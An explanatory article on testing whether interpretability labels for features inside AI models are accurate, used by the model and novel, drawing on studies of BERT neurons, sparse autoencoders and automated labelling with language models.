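# Testing Whether a Concept Found Inside an AI Model Is Real, Correctly Named and New

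## How features get their names, and three claims a name can make

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model between its input and its output. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists layer by layer and ends with a prediction of the next word. Models of proteins or board games work in much the same way. Nobody sets the numbers in between by hand or knows beforehand what they stand for, so researchers look for patterns in them and give the patterns names, such as "truth" or "references to coffee". A name may describe what the model tracks, or it may be a projection of what the researcher expected to see. The two are hard to tell apart. For example, there is room for doubt about whether a neuron in the language model BERT really detected song titles, and about what a protein model's "stability" feature responds to.

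### Activations, features and two ways to find them

An activation is a number that a model computes as it processes an input. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but suppose a toy model has only four. They are (2, 1, 3, 1) when it reads the word "bridge" and (1, 2, 3, 0.5) when it reads "sandwich".

The simplest thing to study is a neuron, which is one position in the list, but single neurons often respond to unrelated inputs. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) explains that models store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. So researchers also study directions, which are fixed sets of weights, one for each activation. To apply the direction (0.5, −1, 0, 2), we multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results, an operation called the dot product. "Bridge" gives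 1 − 1 + 0 + 2 = 2, and "sandwich" gives 0.5 − 2 + 0 + 1 = −0.5. The direction responds to "bridge" and not to "sandwich", although no single neuron is reserved for bridges. A feature is a neuron or a direction treated as one signal that responds to some inputs and not others.

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can train a probe, a small classifier that learns to detect the concept in the activations from examples labelled as having it or not. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no concept at the start. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the first one's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. The strength of each feature is a dot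 product plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. (With a constant of −1, the toy feature has strength 1 on "bridge" and 0 on "sandwich".) Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding the activations accurately and penalises it for switching on many features at once. In these three SAEs, fewer than 300 features were active on average on any one token (a word or piece of a word), and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals.

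The product of all this is a numbered list. Nothing in the training attaches a word to feature 31,164,353.

### From a list of examples to a name

A feature's label is a short description of it in human language. To write one, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model, sort the text by how strongly the feature responds, read the passages at the top of the list, called top-activating examples, and write down the theme they notice. Templeton and colleagues used the 20 strongest inputs for each feature. Those for feature 31,164,353 kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, so the team named it the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Nobody can read millions of such lists, so language models now write many of the labels and score them too, a practice known as auto-interpretation.

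Templeton's team checked the name by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 pieces of text matched it. The match was very good where the feature fired strongly and got worse as the activations weakened. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, pointed out that the median text on which the feature is active at all was rated "irrelevant", and that the name fitted fewer than a tenth of the activations (an estimate made by eye from the published graph). The post compared this to calling water "the drowning liquid". One commenter replied that strong activations matter more to the model's predictions than weak ones, so counting them all equally is unfair to the label. That is a reasonable defence of the name as a description of the feature at full strength, but most activations are weak, and it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what those mean.

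Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, state the general point in one line: "A feature description is a hypothesis about its behavior." They count a label that rests only on selected activating examples as weak evidence, and they ask for different tests according to what a researcher wants to conclude. For a label, three possible conclusions matter most:

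- The feature responds to the named concept, and not to a surface pattern, meaning a simpler property of the input that usually accompanies the concept and could explain the same activations.
- The model uses the feature in producing its output.
- The concept is new to people.

Each of the three claims requires a different kind of evidence, but readers can easily take a sentence like "the model has learned X" to make all three.

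### Does the feature respond to the named concept?

People ran into trouble by collecting examples that fit long before language models existed. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, gave 29 psychology undergraduates the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that these obeyed a simple rule he had in mind. To find the rule, they wrote down their own sets of three numbers, with a reason for each set, and he told them each time whether the set obeyed it. They were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. One student tried 8 10 12, 14 16 18, 20 22 24 and 1 3 5, heard "yes" every time, and announced that each number is two more than the one before.

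The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six of the 29 participants got it at their first announcement, thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more wrong rules, and one never announced a rule. The six who were right the first time had tried an average of 8.0 sets of numbers before announcing a rule, compared with 3.68 for those whose first rule was wrong. For every set that agreed with the reasons they had written down, they tried an average of 1.79 that did not, compared with 0.24 for the others.

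Psychologists came to call this confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that agrees with what one already believes. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought the name was too harsh. People tend to test cases that they expect to have the property, which Klayman and Ha called a positive test strategy, and under common conditions it works well. It fails in Wason's task because the guess is narrower than the true rule. Every set that goes up by two is also an increasing set, so testing such sets can never produce a "no". If the true rule had been "consecutive even numbers", the student's 1 3 5 would have received a "no" and refuted her guess immediately.

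A label can describe only part of what a feature responds to. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined SAE features of Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, and found one with the automatic label "references to coffee". It fired on the token "coff", in "coffee shop" and also in "coffin". Someone who tested the label by writing sentences about coffee would keep getting results that confirmed it. Another feature, labelled as responding to "Morocco", fired on words containing the letters "mor". The paper gives a handful of such cases and no estimate of how common they are. Another coffee feature in the same model worked as expected, responding to "espresso" and to German and Japanese text about coffee.

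Reading the top-activating examples has the opposite weakness. The feature fires on all of them, so an example the label doesn't cover, such as a coffin, could show that the label is too narrow, but no example can show that it is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires on the pets.

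| Label | Of the pictures on which the neuron fires, how many fit the label | Of the pictures that fit the label, how many make the neuron fire |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| cat | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| pet | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| animal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 |

If a neuron responds to pets, the pictures that excite it also fit the label "animal", so looking only at those pictures cannot show that "animal" is too broad. Looking only at pictures that fit the label cannot show that "dog" is too narrow, because pictures of dogs also excite the neuron. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) has this second limitation because it tests whether the named concept strongly activates the neuron. The concepts it named did so about 1.5 times as often as those named by the best earlier method. The method is therefore better at avoiding labels that are too broad, but a label that is too narrow, such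 as "references to coffee", would probably have passed its test.

A fair test therefore needs both inputs that contain the labelled concept and inputs that don't. These should be held-out data, meaning data set aside while the label is made and used only to test it. Some should be hard negatives, which are inputs that resemble the labelled concept but lack it. For a coffee label, hard negatives could include the word "coffin" and a sentence about tea.

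The usual summary of such a test is the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a feature is rare, a poor label can still get a high AUROC, which is why Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying on it alone. Suppose a feature fires on 10 texts out of 10,000, and its label fits those ten plus ten others on which the feature doesn't fire. The label is wrong for half the texts it fits, but its AUROC is still 0.9995, because those ten errors are a tiny share of the 9,990 negatives. If only those ten are used as negatives, the AUROC drops to 0.5. The score also needs a random baseline, the same analysis run on a model or dictionary that has learned nothing relevant, to show what chance produces.

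Recent work accounts for much of this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) wrote labels from one set of articles and tested them on another. The label writer saw up to ten top examples, plus five from each quarter of the feature's range of activity so that weak responses were considered too. The tests compared up to 50 texts on which the feature fired with 50 random texts on which it didn't, and then with texts on which it didn't fire but a similar feature did.

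Hard negatives work best when each one tests a particular rival label. Templeton's team found a feature that fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a Python program. It also fired on the same slip in two other programming languages, which ruled out a Python feature. It did not fire on "rihgt" in a set of walking directions in English, so it was not a general typo detector. It did fire on division by zero, where nothing is misspelt, so "typos in code" was wrong as well. They settled on the label "errors in code". For more abstract labels, paraphrases can serve the same purpose. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) used a language model to rewrite the texts that most strongly activated a supposed reasoning feature, keeping the reasoning but changing the vocabulary and syntax. If the feature then stops firing, it was probably responding to the wording.

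### Does the model use the feature?

A feature can pass all these tests and still play no part in what the model does. For example, a probe may accurately detect a concept in activations that later layers don't use. Researchers check for this with an intervention, in which they remove the feature (ablation) or strengthen it (steering) and see whether the model's behaviour changes as you would expect from the feature's label. When the Anthropic team raised a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum, Claude's advice on getting to a grocery store down the street changed from walking to walking across a bridge.

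Even striking results like that don't confirm a feature's name, as the coffin case shows. Ronge and colleagues strongly suppressed the "coff" feature and gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unaltered model went on to write about a coffin, while the altered one avoided the word and wrote "casket". The feature does influence the output, but the label "references to coffee" is still wrong. If they had tested only sentences about breakfast, the absence of coffee from the output would have seemed to confirm the label.

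A subtler problem is that an intervention can produce the expected output through a route the model does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with three activations. Input A gives (2, 0, 1) and input B gives (0, 0, 0). The model's output is the sum of the second and third numbers, so it is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the difference comes entirely from the third number. A researcher notices that the direction (1, 1, 0) responds to A and not to B, and copies A's component along that direction into B. B becomes (1, 1, 0), and its output rises to 1, matching A's. But the copied signal came from A's first number, which the model ignores, and changed the output through the second number, which was zero for both inputs. B's third number stayed at 0.

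An intervention can also fail to detect a feature that the model uses. If the model computes the same thing in two places, removing one of them may change nothing. Interventions are still the best available evidence of whether a model uses a feature, but they need controls, such as an edit of equal size in a random direction. They also need a check of the path that the unaltered model follows.

### Did people already have the concept?

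A novel concept is one that the model uses and the relevant human experts did not already have. Applying a known concept to a problem where nobody had thought to use it is a weaker kind of novelty. The Golden Gate Bridge feature could pass every test of response and use without being novel, because people already know about the bridge. Evidence of novelty has to come from outside the model, from the literature, existing measurements and people who know the field well.

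A probe looks for a concept that the researcher supplied, so it is very unlikely to find one that nobody had thought of. Feldhus and Kopf similarly criticize datasets with fixed lists of concepts for excluding whatever is not obvious to a human observer. An SAE needs no such list, but whoever labels its features still has to use existing words and will tend to choose the nearest familiar idea. A feature that nobody can name may be a new concept, but it may also be a mixture of several things or a surface pattern too uninteresting for anyone to have named.

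An unfamiliar description is also poor evidence that a concept is new. Three of Wason's students, told that their rule was wrong, gave the same rule again in different words. One had said that the middle number is the mean of the outer two. She then tried 6 10 14, 7 11 15 and 2 25 48, and said that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third. She appears to have believed that this was a new idea, but she could have seen that it wasn't by noticing that all three sets also fit her first rule. Anyone who thinks a model has found a new concept can make the same comparison, by checking whether a concept already in the textbooks picks out the same inputs that the feature fires on.

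## A BERT neuron that seemed to detect song titles

A list of top-activating examples can contain only text that the researcher chose to run through the model. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) at Google Research saw how much that choice matters when they looked for meaningful neurons in BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, they took 164,246 questions from Quora and read the ones that activated neuron 221 most strongly. One asked about the meaning behind Eric Clapton's song "Angel", another about a song by Johnny Cash, and another about "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. The neuron seemed to detect song titles, or perhaps the wording of such questions.

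They then ran passages from Wikipedia through the same model. The sentences that activated neuron 221 most described Everton football club's talks about a new stadium, an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber, and a recording contract for the band Queen. All three opened with a date, so the neuron seemed to encode historical events. In the top sentences from online novels, characters pulled a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have seen a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

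### How often the patterns appeared

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, the team used four collections totaling 624,712 sentences: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia passages, a random sample of Wikipedia, and the novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 activations in BERT's final layer at the special token that opens every input, whose activations are often used to summarize a whole sentence. They picked neurons at random and listed the ten sentences in a collection that most activated each neuron. They made similar lists for random directions, and also made lists of ten randomly drawn sentences.

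Two annotators read each list. They knew which collection it came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or random ones. Any property shared by at least three of the ten sentences, including sentence length, counted as a pattern.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Lists | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences in a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
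| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

The top examples had more in common than random sentences did. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is poor evidence that a neuron is dedicated to a concept. The patterns also varied by collection, and the team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four.

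Some patterns probably reflected the annotator more than the sentences. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 lists, while another found 40 patterns in 25 lists.

### Why one neuron had several meanings

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion geometrically. Each sentence is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and the top examples for a direction are the points farthest along it. The four collections occupy different parts of this space. A linear classifier could predict with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from, using only the sentence's activations. So the Quora question and the novel sentence farthest along a direction may be far apart and have nothing in common.

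That accounts for the change of pattern, but not for there being a pattern at all. For this the team distinguished three ways in which a model might represent a concept:

- A global concept has a direction along which it becomes more common, wherever in the space you start.
- A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region that one collection occupies.
- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which they become more common.

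BERT tends to place similar sentences close together. If the sentences farthest in some direction in a collection happen to be a cluster of questions about songs, they will fill the top of the list, even though the direction has nothing to do with songs elsewhere.

To test this, the team found the ten nearest neighbours of each top sentence and measured how similar the sentence was to them. They compared these similarities with those among the top sentences. If the top ten are just a cluster of neighbours, the two sets of similarities should overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for lists with a pattern and 0.010 for lists without one (p = 0.0004). This difference supports the explanation, but both averages are very low, so the result doesn't show that clusters account for most of the patterns.

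BERT does have some global directions. The team sorted each of the four text collections by a neuron's activation, cut it into five equal groups, and counted how often a given word appeared in each group. By chance, the count would rise or fall steadily across all five groups 1.7% of the time. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs had such a trend, depending on the collection. Only 1.9% had it in all four, though that is still far more than chance would produce. Most trends found in one collection are therefore missing from at least one of the others. The tokens with the most consistent trends were also much more ordinary than song titles. The double quotation mark came first, with a steady trend along 125 of the 768 neurons, followed by "can", "is" and "are".

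A few odd sentences made the Quora lists look more meaningful than they were. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric, full of doubled quotation marks, was among the top ten for 56 neurons. The most unusual 1% of questions took up 48% of the places in the top-ten lists. However, the illusion remained when the team left out this 1%, and even the most unusual 10%.

### What the top ten leave out

Suppose that a feature simply counts quotation marks, and that we run 10,000 questions through the model. The numbers here are invented. 9,000 of the questions have no quotation marks, so the feature is silent. The other 1,000 look like this:

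| Strength of the feature | Questions | About songs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 90 | 27 |
| 2 | 900 | 45 |

The top ten questions each have eight quotation marks, around a song title and several bits of the lyrics, so they all fit the label "song titles". But only 82 of the 1,000 questions that activate the feature are about songs, so ten drawn at random from those 1,000 would include about one song question. The rest might ask about proverbs, films or slang words, and a reader would soon notice the quotation marks. The proportion is invented but plausible, since most activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature don't seem to fit its name either.

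Held-out data doesn't help if it is just more top examples from the same website, because those would be about songs too. A better test is a question about a song typed without quotation marks, which would not activate this feature. Sampling the whole range of activations is also limited, because it can only find what is in the collection. If we ran novels through the same model, the strongest examples would be rapid dialogue, and "conversation" would look like a good label.

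The top ten sentences can also hide a concept that the model represents. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a direction that combines ten global concepts, in a collection where each sentence expresses just one of them. The top ten might then contain one sentence for each concept, and a reader would see no pattern.

### Pool tables and horses

Image models have the same problem. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a model trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They labelled its neurons with an established method that matches each neuron to objects people have marked in a set of pictures, once using the ADE20k set and once using Pascal. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool-table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

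Such neurons usually don't seem to respond to both things. When Ramaswamy and colleagues checked each neuron against the label from the other set, the score was usually below the method's own threshold for a match. They suspect that the labels differ because the two sets have different contents. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones.

Explanations of the model's predictions also changed. The main concepts behind the prediction "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

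The team also trained a direction for each of 32 concepts on each set of pictures. These directions detected their concepts well, with an average AUROC above 0.85. But the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The two directions could both be right, because a large model can have many directions that separate pictures with rocks from pictures without, but it would be a mistake to call either one the model's only direction for rocks.

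Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using pictures similar to those the model was trained on. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) propose a statistical remedy in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. They resample the same pictures 100 times, label the neuron each time, and report the smallest set of labels that covers at least 95 of the runs. This is a good way to check whether a label depends on a few lucky pictures, but it can't reveal whether the label depends on the whole collection. For example, resampling the Quora questions would mostly have turned up songs again.

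Testing a label on new data is a harder test. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) labelled 64 neurons and then tested the labels on new pictures from Google Images. Half of the neurons passed, which meant activating for at least 80% of the pictures of the named concept. A neuron can pass and still respond to many other things. One that passed activated for 95% of the pictures of snowy mountains, but also for 53% of the pictures of other things.

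### Do broader data and sparse autoencoders solve it?

An obvious response is to search a more varied collection of text. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that their study may avoid the illusion for this reason. They used the Pile, a large mixture of books, code, academic writing and other text. Each of their lists of top examples drew on at least two parts of the Pile, and most drew on three to five. They also chose neurons each tied to predicting one word, such as "go", which should behave more consistently than neurons picked at random.

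They concede that a neuron's strongest activations could still all come from one kind of text. This seems to be a serious worry for BERT, because when Bolukbasi's team compared each neuron's top ten activations in two collections, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. Where they don't overlap, merging the collections would give a top ten taken entirely from one of them. It is safer to make a separate list for each collection and check whether the same label fits every list.

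Another response is that neurons and random directions were always likely to be mixtures, and that features from a sparse autoencoder should be cleaner. At least one case is encouraging. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined a Llama 3.1 feature that seemed to fire when the model was about to make up a number or date. The label came from a dataset built for studying such errors, but it also fitted the top examples from 10,000 samples of general chat, which included clinical dialogues and statements in German from a telecoms company. This is one feature, and the check again relied on top examples.

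A broader test went less well. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features of the language model Gemma 2 that show whether a question can be answered from the information given. The best features were right about 80% of the time on the reading-comprehension questions used for the search. A few of these also did well on similar questions from another dataset, but badly on yes-or-no questions. The original search had missed features in an earlier layer that worked well for yes-or-no questions, equations with missing values and questions about celebrities. The name "answerability" would therefore have been too broad for the best feature from that search. Probes were right about 90% of the time on the original questions, but their accuracy also varied a great deal on other questions, so they were not a safe alternative.

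An SAE's dictionary also depends on the text it was trained on. The forum post *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* describes SAEs for a small chat model. An SAE trained on web text failed to break down the model's "refusal direction", which is linked to declining requests, into a few meaningful features, but one trained on chat data did much better.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. When the text changes, for example from web pages to financial filings, the main directions in which the activations vary change too, and the old dictionary no longer lines up with them. They realign the dictionary without changing which features fire or how strongly. On a prompt that should lead to the word "American", they calculated how much the three strongest features favoured nationality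 words over other words. The total was −0.55 with the old dictionary and +1.39 with the realigned one. So a name based on the words a feature promotes can also depend on the data the dictionary was trained on.

The cleanest test of labels keeps the meaning of the text fixed and changes only its form. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet and which software can convert exactly from one to the other. He ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma 3, a newer model in the same family. He selected SAE features that fired on both the English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, and whose machine-written labels described a topic. If such a label is right, the feature should also fire on the same sentence in Serbian.

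In layer 53 of 62, the features missed 7.3% of English paraphrases, 15.4% of the original Russian sentences, 25.6% of the Serbian sentences in Latin letters and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. The selection favours English and Russian, so the gap between those languages and Serbian is probably too large. This bias doesn't affect the comparison between the two alphabets, because the words are identical. In layer 16 the alphabets made almost no difference (20.8% and 21.3%).

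One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in every version except Serbian Cyrillic. The label was reasonable, but a reader could not have predicted the exception from it. Karne notes that a more general feature may fire in place of the missing one. *DECODE* (2026) describes a related problem called feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions where another feature fires instead. Tests that look at one feature at a time don't detect this problem. The model may well have represented the Cyrillic sentence as being about an athlete, but anyone watching only the "Olympic athletes" feature would have missed it.

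## Labels written and scored by language models

A language model wrote the "Olympic athletes" label. Auto-interpretation of this kind goes back to May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, described a project at OpenAI that used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. The procedure has three steps:

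1. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron, along with the activation at each token, and writes a short label.
2. GPT-4 gets the label and some other passages without their activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token. This is known as simulation.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

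Suppose a neuron fires on the word "not", but only after "do", "does" or "did", and GPT-4 labels it "the word 'not'". On the sentence "She did not eat the soup", GPT-4 uses the label to predict the neuron's activity correctly at every word, so the correlation between predicted and actual activity is 1. If we add "It is not raining", GPT-4 predicts activity at the second "not", where the neuron is silent, and the correlation over all ten words drops to 0.67. Simulation can therefore show that a label is too broad, but only if the test includes a sentence like the second one.

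OpenAI published labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's labels were worse than human-written ones. According to the project's credits, the labels were also too broad.

### An audit of the best labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked the highest-scoring labels. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of neurons in the project.

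They looked for two kinds of error. A false positive is text that fits the label but doesn't activate the neuron. To find these, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence. A false negative is text that activates the neuron but doesn't fit the label. They looked for these by searching a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and having GPT-3.5 judge whether each token fit the label. They checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and threw out the rest.

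The labels had a precision of 64%, meaning that 64% of the text that fitted a label activated the neuron, and a recall of 50%, meaning that half of the text that activated the neuron fitted the label. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), is the usual way to combine the two, and is low if either is low. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for labels paired with neurons at random, so the labels contained real information. But a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday and not on one about Thursday, and also fired on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labelled as responding to the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists, fired for Einstein but not for Stephen Hawking.

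Such labels could score 0.8 because OpenAI's score used only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001", so half of the label is wrong. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages contains it is about 0.5%, so the label will almost certainly get a perfect score.

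The audit is a little unfair because it counts any activation above zero as firing, while OpenAI claimed only that a label scoring 0.8 accounts for most of the neuron's *strongest* activity. A neuron that responds strongly to years and faintly to many other things would have low recall in the audit, but its label could still be appropriate. The low threshold doesn't explain the false positives, however, such as "Thursday", on which the "days of the week" neuron did not fire.

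Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 uses the neurons as their labels suggest. For example, they gave the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is", but replaced the activations of some neurons with those from the same prompt about 2000. If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. Neurons chosen by their labels did about as well as randomly chosen ones on every task except those involving numbers. Neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the concept did much better. So GPT-2 had neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the labels were a poor way to find them.

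Some of the labels were also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of all the project's labels contain the phrase "related to". One label was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark should count as a success or a failure. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal notation, such as a programming language, might be better than English for writing labels.

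### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model has to predict a number for every token. In July 2024, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, proposed tests that need less compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) developed these tests further. The tests use the label as a classifier, which should separate text that activates the feature from text that doesn't.

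In **detection**, a language model reads the label and five short passages, and answers yes or no to whether each passage fits the label. In **fuzzing**, some tokens in each passage are highlighted, and the model judges whether they fit the label. The highlighted tokens are sometimes the ones on which the feature fires and sometimes others. Guessing scores about 0.5 on both tests. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, Paulo and colleagues estimate that testing 100,000 features on 100 passages each would cost $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. Simulation would cost between $3,600 and $18,700.

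Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation and seem to agree with human ratings about as well. When people rated how well 81 labels described the text, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection.

Fuzzing and detection catch different faults, so it is worth running both. One feature of Gemma 2 had the label "verbs that link a subject to additional information", and fired mostly on the word "is" in sentences such as "this is technically correct syntax". The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer could identify a highlighted "is" as a linking verb, but without the highlight it could not tell which of the many sentences containing "is" would activate the feature.

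The tests that take less compute also let Paulo's team score labels over the whole range of activations. Their main comparison used 100 passages on which the feature was active, ten from each tenth of the range, and 100 on which it was inactive. This revealed flaws in some labels based only on top-activating examples. One such label described a buffer, meaning something that separates or protects. When the label writer saw examples from the whole range, it added "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. The wider sample solved the coffee and coffin problem in this case, but it can also hide a pattern. For another feature, the top examples led to a label about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while the full range led to a vague label about prepositions and possession that scored 0.54. On average, the full range gave better labels.

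In an experiment described in the forum post *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, labels scored close to chance on examples ranked just below the ones used to write them. The experiment labelled each of 40 features in Gemma 3 from its five strongest examples, then tested the label on the sixth to fifteenth strongest. One label was about Redbubble, a site that prints designs on demand. The top three examples discussed selling on Redbubble, but the fourth was from a honey shop and the eighth was an article about an Indian bandit. According to the post, the scoring may have been at fault as well as the labels, and 40 features is a small sample. Still, the test examples were all near the top of the list, where a label should do best.

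A low score doesn't always mean a feature is meaningless. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes Gemma 2 produce words about reputation. The text that activates it has no simple description, so its detection score was only 0.6, but its effect on the output is easy to describe. For features like this, they propose testing the label against the text the model writes when they strengthen the feature.

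High scores also need careful interpretation. The median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, but *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that dictionaries with randomly set parts can score comparably to trained ones on such measures. The scorer must also interpret vague labels, as Huang's team did. Paulo's team instructed their scorer with example answers for the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". In these answers, a passage about a tackle and a guard counts as fitting the label, but one about a defensive end does not.

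### Why random inactive text makes the test easy

Suppose, using invented numbers, that we run a million tokens through the model. The feature that fires on "not" after "do", "does" or "did" activates on 1,000 of them, and "not" occurs 5,000 times in all. The label "the word 'not'" therefore fits all 1,000 tokens that activate the feature and 4,000 that don't.

The label's recall is 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1, its precision is 1,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.2, and its F1 is 0.33. Four out of five tokens it predicts to be active are inactive. But EleutherAI summarized its tests with balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on active and inactive examples. The label correctly classifies all 1,000 active tokens and 995,000 of the 999,000 inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.998.

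The label "'not' after 'did'", by contrast, is too narrow. It fits 400 of the 1,000 active tokens and no other tokens. The last two columns show the average result of a test with 100 active tokens and 100 inactive ones.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct, with random inactive tokens | Correct, with other uses of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 99.8% | 50% |
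| "not" after "did" | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 70% | 70% |
| "not" after "do", "does" or "did" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

When the inactive tokens are chosen at random, the broad label scores almost perfectly and well above the narrow one, despite having a lower F1. About two-thirds of such tests would contain no tokens that the broad label gets wrong. So anyone who picks labels by this score will tend to pick broad ones.

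The broad label scores slightly lower on detection because detection uses whole passages. In Paulo's tests these were 32 tokens long, and about 12 in 100 random inactive passages of that length would contain some other "not". The label would still be right about 94% of the time. Most real features are rarer than this one and fire on less than 0.1% of the data, so the text that would expose a bad label is usually rarer too.

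Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random inactive text cannot show whether a feature fires on a word everywhere or only in a certain context, because the word will hardly ever appear in that text. Hard negatives, which are inactive texts chosen to be similar to the active ones, solve this. EleutherAI tried using text that activates a feature with a similar direction. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) instead searched for sentences that resemble the active ones, and concluded that automatic labels tend to be too broad and that the existing tests are biased.

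For anyone who wants to use a feature as a detector, precision on ordinary text matters more than a score on hard negatives, which doesn't estimate how often the label will be wrong in practice. If "not" occurred twice as often outside those phrases, the precision would fall from 0.2 to 0.11, but the 50% in the table would stay the same.

### When the feature stays silent on matching text

If text fits a label but doesn't activate the feature, the label may be too broad. Or the label may fairly describe the examples, and the feature may miss many similar cases. The second possibility would be worrying for a feature called "harmful requests", because people might rely on it to catch all harmful requests.

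To separate the two explanations, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a feature and had it write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. In early trials they also gave the writing model the feature's automatic label, but this made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. They think this was because some labels were too general.

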